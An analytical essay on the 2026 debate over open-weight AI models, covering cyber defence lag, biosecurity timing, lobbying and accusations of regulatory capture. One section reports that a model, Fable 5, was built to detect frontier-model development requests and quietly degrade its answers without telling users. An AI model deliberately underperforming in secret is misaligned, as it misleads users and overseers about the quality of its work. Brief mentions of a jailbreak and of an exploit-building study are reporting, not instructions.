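The defenders' problem is a stronger reason for open models. Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed labs can meet part of the need by giving vetted defenders versions of their models with fewer restrictions. That is little help to a small company that is hacked before it has applied for access, or to one that cannot send its passwords to an outside server.

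Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, goes further and says that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, told The Next Web that this was overstated (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). He said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

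### What six months would buy

If open models eventually match closed ones, withholding weights mainly delays the spread of their capabilities. The length of the delay depends on the open–closed lag, the time the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI measures this lag with an index that combines many tests, and its *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The latest figure for hacking is six to seven months, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on October 16, 2026.

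| Measured by | Date | Skill tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |

These figures come from different tests, so the table does not show that the lag is growing. The lag AISI measured had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025. Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview also implies a shorter lag than Barry's, because the two models were released less than five months apart. Six months is a reasonable rough estimate of the lag in hacking.

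For software, defenders can do a lot in that time. In an early project with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users in its next major version. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that once Mozilla had Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. Over six months, Mozilla would fix about 180 bugs at the old rate and about 2,500 at the April rate. Through Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 came out.

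Fixing a flaw protects only the people who install the fix. It can even expose everyone else, because an attacker can study a published fix to work out what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3. They imitated an unsophisticated hacker and gave the model fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. For all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, the model built a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it.

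Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours, although the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. The researchers did not say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

Firefox now ships updates every week, so its developers can make good use of a six-month head start and then close most of the remaining gap by releasing fixes faster. A hospital with old scanners, or a water company whose control system can't be shut down for maintenance, may need years to install such fixes. The developer who writes at jyn.dev likewise argues that AI can now find and fix the flaws in time, and that deploying the fixes is the hard part.

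A vaccine takes longer still, and scientists can't start on one until they know what it must protect against. Amodei's example was Operation Warp Speed, the US program that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, but the final large US trials didn't start until six and a half months later. US regulators authorized the first vaccines in December, and vaccinating most of the population took much of the following year.

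A six-month lag before a dangerous model spreads is even less helpful than that comparison suggests, because nobody would yet know which virus an attacker might choose, and so which vaccine to develop. Governments could still use the time to stockpile masks, improve the monitoring of new diseases and press companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, all of which would help.

Scott Alexander, the blogger whose essay prompted Sutskever's 2016 email, is less worried about moving too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he expects AI to make small biological attacks somewhat deadlier before it makes enormous ones possible, and governments to clamp down after the first deaths. He notes that the median death toll in known non-government bioterrorist incidents is zero. But he concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be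 no small attack to serve as a warning before enormous ones become possible.

A delay in publishing weights can therefore be enough to address the hacking risk, because each flaw that defenders repair makes a published model a little less dangerous. Six months would be far too short for a model that could help start a pandemic, and one lab's decision to withhold its weights would protect people only until another developer published an equally capable model.

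## Whether safety arguments protect the labs' market position

Withholding a dangerous model does little good if a competitor publishes a similar one a few months later. A lab that believes its own warnings therefore has a reason to ask the government to restrict its competitors too. Critics accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture because a lab that only wanted less competition would have a reason to make the same request.

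### Profit, motive and truth

The accusation usually combines three claims that each need different evidence: that closed labs profit from limits on open models, that they warn about safety because they profit, and that their warnings are therefore false.

The claim that restricting open models would help the labs profit is sound. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. If open models win, AI becomes more like a commodity, which could squeeze the margins of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Restrictions could also hurt the two labs by making AI more expensive and slowing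 its adoption, but this loss would probably be smaller than the gain, since many customers who lost a cheap model would buy a more expensive one. Amodei concedes that a ban on Chinese models would shield American companies from competition.

Motive is harder to prove, because a company can profit from a warning and still believe it. A critic would need private documents that contradict the company's public reasons, or a position that changes whenever the company's interests do. Altman's 2022 email to his board is evidence of this kind against OpenAI. Anthropic's critics in the 2026 dispute cite no comparable evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*, which otherwise criticizes the company, says that Amodei has made the same argument about releasing weights for years.

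Even a proven commercial motive would not make the warnings false. Anthropic's reasons for talking about GLM-5.3 don't change what the model can do to a computer network, and AISI, which sells no models, has also found that open models are only months behind closed ones at hacking. Motive matters most when outsiders have to take a lab's word, for example about a model that nobody else has tested. In such cases, it is a good reason to demand an independent check.

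### Lobbying and the July letter

OpenAI and Anthropic spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic spent nearly $2 million of that, and it spent more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, according to *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, among other issues. The spending totals indicate how much effort the companies put into lobbying, but not which policies they asked for.

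The Trump administration was preparing a framework under which labs would submit their most advanced models for government review before release. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were quietly lobbying for the reviews to cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, and were raising alarms about Chinese open models. Some of those competitors wanted the government to concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were the most capable. Both positions served the companies that held them, but OpenAI and Anthropic's is easier to defend on safety grounds because they had discussed using a test of dangerous capabilities to decide which models needed a longer review.

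*美媒：OpenAI游说美国限制中国开源模型，黄仁勋马斯克公开反对* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, summarized a similar story in The New York Times. Five people told the newspaper that the two labs had been voicing concern to regulators about Chinese open models. Altman and other executives publicly supported open source while OpenAI's allies privately pushed for restrictions. Neither story shows Anthropic asking for a ban, but a company that warns officials about a competitor's product while they are considering a ban can expect the warning to count in favor of one.

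The reports of a possible ban set off a public campaign. Nearly 200 American startups warned that a ban would put hundreds of companies like them out of business and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). On July 24, 25 organizations published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". They included Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Nvidia, which makes most AI chips. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. PPC Land counted 77 signatories after three days. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by August 2, and Amazon had signed by then.

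The signatories argued that competition prevents a small group from capturing the gains from AI, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They acknowledged that changes to a model are hard to trace or reverse once its weights are released. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions", a phrase that does not rule out later ones.

Anthropic's refusal to sign attracted more attention than the letter. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote that the company would not stop until it had kneecapped open source. Bill Gurley of the investment firm Benchmark said that open weights compete with Anthropic's business strategy. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed that the late signatures left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on.

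A company protecting its sales would refuse to sign the letter, but so would a company that thought the letter was wrong about safety. Amodei said he agreed with much of it but objected to its claims about safeguards and cyber defense. OpenAI's signature is even weaker evidence of its beliefs. OpenAI gave up nothing by signing, since it went on selling closed models, and signing ended some awkward publicity.

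### What happened with Fable 5

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, and OpenAI has a similar rule. Such terms are common among software companies and don't need a safety argument to justify them. In June 2026, however, Anthropic built a related restriction into a model, Fable 5. According to the technical documentation, the model would detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit the quality of its answers without telling the user.

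After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought the company should have dropped the restriction entirely. The restriction has a safety rationale, since many researchers worry about AI speeding up the development of more powerful AI, but it also hinders anyone trying to catch up with Anthropic. Keeping it secret was worse, because a customer who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed or had been restricted. Jacks makes a very similar complaint about Apple, that customers cannot inspect what they are asked to rely on.

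Days later, on June 12, the government restricted Anthropic's own models. It ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had launched three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak behind the order had exposed only minor, previously known flaws, which other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that access would resume the next day.

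The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic and the companies behind the open-weights letter made similar arguments. Both said that restricting one set of models punishes law-abiding users while the capability remains available elsewhere. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the order as proof that customers cannot rely on American models. But Anthropic's position is consistent, as The Next Web conceded. Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model that it could monitor and withdraw, and never asked to publish the weights.

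The episode complicates the claim that Anthropic warns about danger because doing so is profitable. The Financial Times found that about five in every 1,000 words in Anthropic's public statements in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, eight times the rate for OpenAI. According to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), critics accused the company of helping to trigger the order. If they are right, its warnings cost it nearly three weeks of sales of its best public model. The loss doesn't prove that Anthropic was sincere, since a commercial strategy can backfire. But it does show that talking about danger is a risky way to protect a business, because officials who take the warnings seriously may act against whoever gave them. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on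 Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Even in its June statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law set out a clear and fair process. Such a law would still bind the company, but a large lab may well prefer predictable rules to an unexpected government letter.

### Whom Anthropic's demands burden

In his July statement, Amodei asked the government for three things: tighter controls on chips, action against distillation, and mandatory testing of capable models.

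Chip controls mainly hurt Chinese developers and Nvidia, which loses sales, while Anthropic gives up almost nothing. American startups that build on Chinese open models would also lose out if those models improved more slowly. Still, Amodei's call for chip controls follows from his main fear, that an authoritarian state will have the most powerful models. If a country can't make enough advanced chips, refusing to sell them is the most direct way to slow it down, whether or not its developers publish their models' weights.

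Action against distillation helps Anthropic most directly. Anthropic told a Senate committee in June that the Chinese company Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation operation against it, and the White House accused Moonshot of using Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, doubts the accusation against Moonshot because Fable 5 had been available only briefly. He also finds it odd that companies now call distillation theft when they trained their models on other people's work, including pirated books in Anthropic's case.

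Masnick (Techdirt, 2026) mainly objects that Anthropic says it opposes a ban on open models but wants to outlaw the conditions that make good ones possible. He thinks its demand for a crackdown on distillation reveals this. He argues that if testing catches dangerous models however they were made, the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. Mandatory testing can also turn into paperwork that only the largest companies can afford.

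Masnick is right that testing would cover distilled models if criminals were the only worry. But Amodei proposed the crackdown mainly to slow down the Chinese state, which would hardly submit a military model to an American test. Amodei's argument is weak for a different reason. He most fears Chinese models *more* powerful than American ones, yet he says himself that distillation can't produce even an equal. Distillation can bring China within a few months of American models, which is a reason for some concern. Still, of all his demands, this one has the weakest security case and most clearly benefits Anthropic commercially.

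The effect of a rule against distillation on American open-model developers depends on how lawmakers write it. The July letter calls distillation a widely used and legitimate technique and supports targeted measures against unlawful copying. Amodei says he wants targeted measures too. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could in practice restrict even independently developed models, presumably because developers would have to prove where their models' abilities came from.

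### Testing and the small developer

Anthropic responds to the complaint about testing by saying that small developers would be exempt and closed labs would not. Amodei said in July that tests should cover all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, including Anthropic's own. He praised industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. In August he wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to design rules that slow down frontier companies and favor smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic endorsed, applies its strictest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

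To see how much the exemption matters, suppose that testing a model costs $10 million regardless of who makes it, and that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. These figures are invented.

| Hypothetical lab | Annual revenue | Testing cost without an exemption | Testing cost with an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed lab | $50 billion | 0.02% of revenue | 0.02% of revenue |
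| Small open lab | $40 million | 25% of revenue | Nothing |

Without the exemption, the same test would be a negligible expense for the large lab but could ruin the small one. The exemption leaves the whole cost to the large lab, which mostly answers Masnick's worry about paperwork. His worry is still justified for a law written without one.

An exemption based on revenue would protect small labs but leave a gap in safety, since a small company can publish a dangerous model. An exemption based on capability, which Amodei described in July, would close that gap but might not protect small labs. If Nous Research retrained one of today's strongest open models, as it did with earlier ones, the result could be capable enough to need testing, even though Nous has a tiny fraction of Anthropic's revenue. A sensible law could let a small developer rely on the original model's tests unless the developer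 had added dangerous abilities.

Passing the test is the larger burden. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it relied on filters, monitoring and a rule that it would keep customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. A developer that publishes weights can't do any of this once people have the model. A closed model could therefore pass while an equally capable open one failed. If the government could block models that failed, applying the same rule to both kinds would amount to a ban on the most capable open models.

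Masnick is right to that extent. But whether the result would be unfair depends on whether releasing a model adds that much danger. An open model could also pass if developers found safer ways to train it, and Amodei points to research on this by Anthropic and the company AE Studio.

Smaller labs have a more immediate complaint about the tests. In August the White House reviewed its evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it. Critics told Nolan (2026) that the government might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. Companies that have seen the framework can design their next models to meet it, an advantage they would have even if the tests were free. The obvious remedy is to publish the framework, or at least enough of it for developers to prepare.

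Amodei also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of frontier AI companies published on July 28. According to Willison, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Any slowdown would mainly affect the leading companies, including Anthropic, and give others time to catch up. But if a government also gained the power to block training, it could use that power against an open-model developer just as the developer reached the frontier.

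Sacks repeated in August that Amodei's strategy is regulatory capture, using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. He said a federal agency for AI would be like the DMV, the state offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues, and would handicap the United States against China. Kahn replied that large companies also find it easier to meet safety rules for restaurants and cars, yet both industries remain competitive. His examples are a fair answer to the claim that regulation must end competition, but they are less reassuring about AI, where a few months' delay can make a model obsolete.

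### What would count as capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, a company that lobbies for a rule that benefits the public has not captured the regulator, even if the company also makes money from the rule. Sacks therefore can't establish capture just by showing that Anthropic would gain. He also has to show that the public would lose, and that depends largely on whether the safety arguments are right.

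The researchers conducted 17 interviews with experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They asked what captured policy would look like and gave the experts a list of ways companies exert influence. Experts pointed to agenda-setting, where companies steer which problems and solutions officials consider, in 15 interviews and to direct advocacy in 13. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

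Most of the experts feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none, the opposite of what Anthropic's critics allege. Companies' use of policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One said AI companies had yet to turn their products into successful businesses, so they were not trying to build barriers around them. The other said regulation could hardly add to the barrier to entry when training a model cost a billion dollars.

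The first of these reasons is out of date. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026. The second still applies to companies that train a leading model from scratch, but not to those that retrain someone else's model or train their own on its outputs. The study is therefore better evidence about how influence works than about what Anthropic wants in 2026.

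One comment that has held up better came from a former congressional staffer, who said large companies may want lawmakers to make their existing practices mandatory, so that they spend little more while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic already tests its models before release, so mandatory testing would add less to its costs than to those of a competitor that does not. The strongest counterevidence is Anthropic's support for rules stricter than its main competitor will accept. In Massachusetts it endorsed a bill that required independent testing every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those provisions.

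### The critics' own interests

Wei and colleagues also questioned whether some accusations of capture were sincere, because the accusations seemed to serve the accusers' own interests. Their examples included statements by Andreessen Horowitz and by Clem Delangue of Hugging Face. Both organizations were among the first to sign the July letter.

Nvidia has the clearest interest, since running more models takes more chips. Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that open models could become more important to Nvidia as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend on it less. The letter's signatories also asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, much of which would presumably come from Nvidia's chips. Microsoft profits when customers run open models on its cloud. Replit, which sells a tool for building software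 with AI, pays other companies for models, and its president told Forlini that he would welcome Chinese pressure on prices. OpenAI may simply want to keep the government from deciding which models companies can offer.

Google's and Amazon's interests are harder to classify. Both signed despite having invested billions of dollars in closed labs, including Anthropic. But they also rent out computing power, so they can earn money whether open or closed models prevail.

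Jacks is in a similar position to Nvidia, on a much smaller scale. OSS Capital is not on the August list of signatories that Microsoft published, but two of its portfolio companies, Nous Research and Liquid AI, are. A rule that kept the strongest open models off the market would deprive Nous of the kind of models it has worked with, and Jacks would share in the loss.

Neither the signatories' financial interests nor Anthropic's revenue makes their arguments wrong. Hugging Face did need a model on its own servers during the July breach, even though Nvidia gains when people believe this. The law firm Mishcon de Reya examined Anthropic's proposals and found the company's cybersecurity concerns credible, but thought that restricting access might favor large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.
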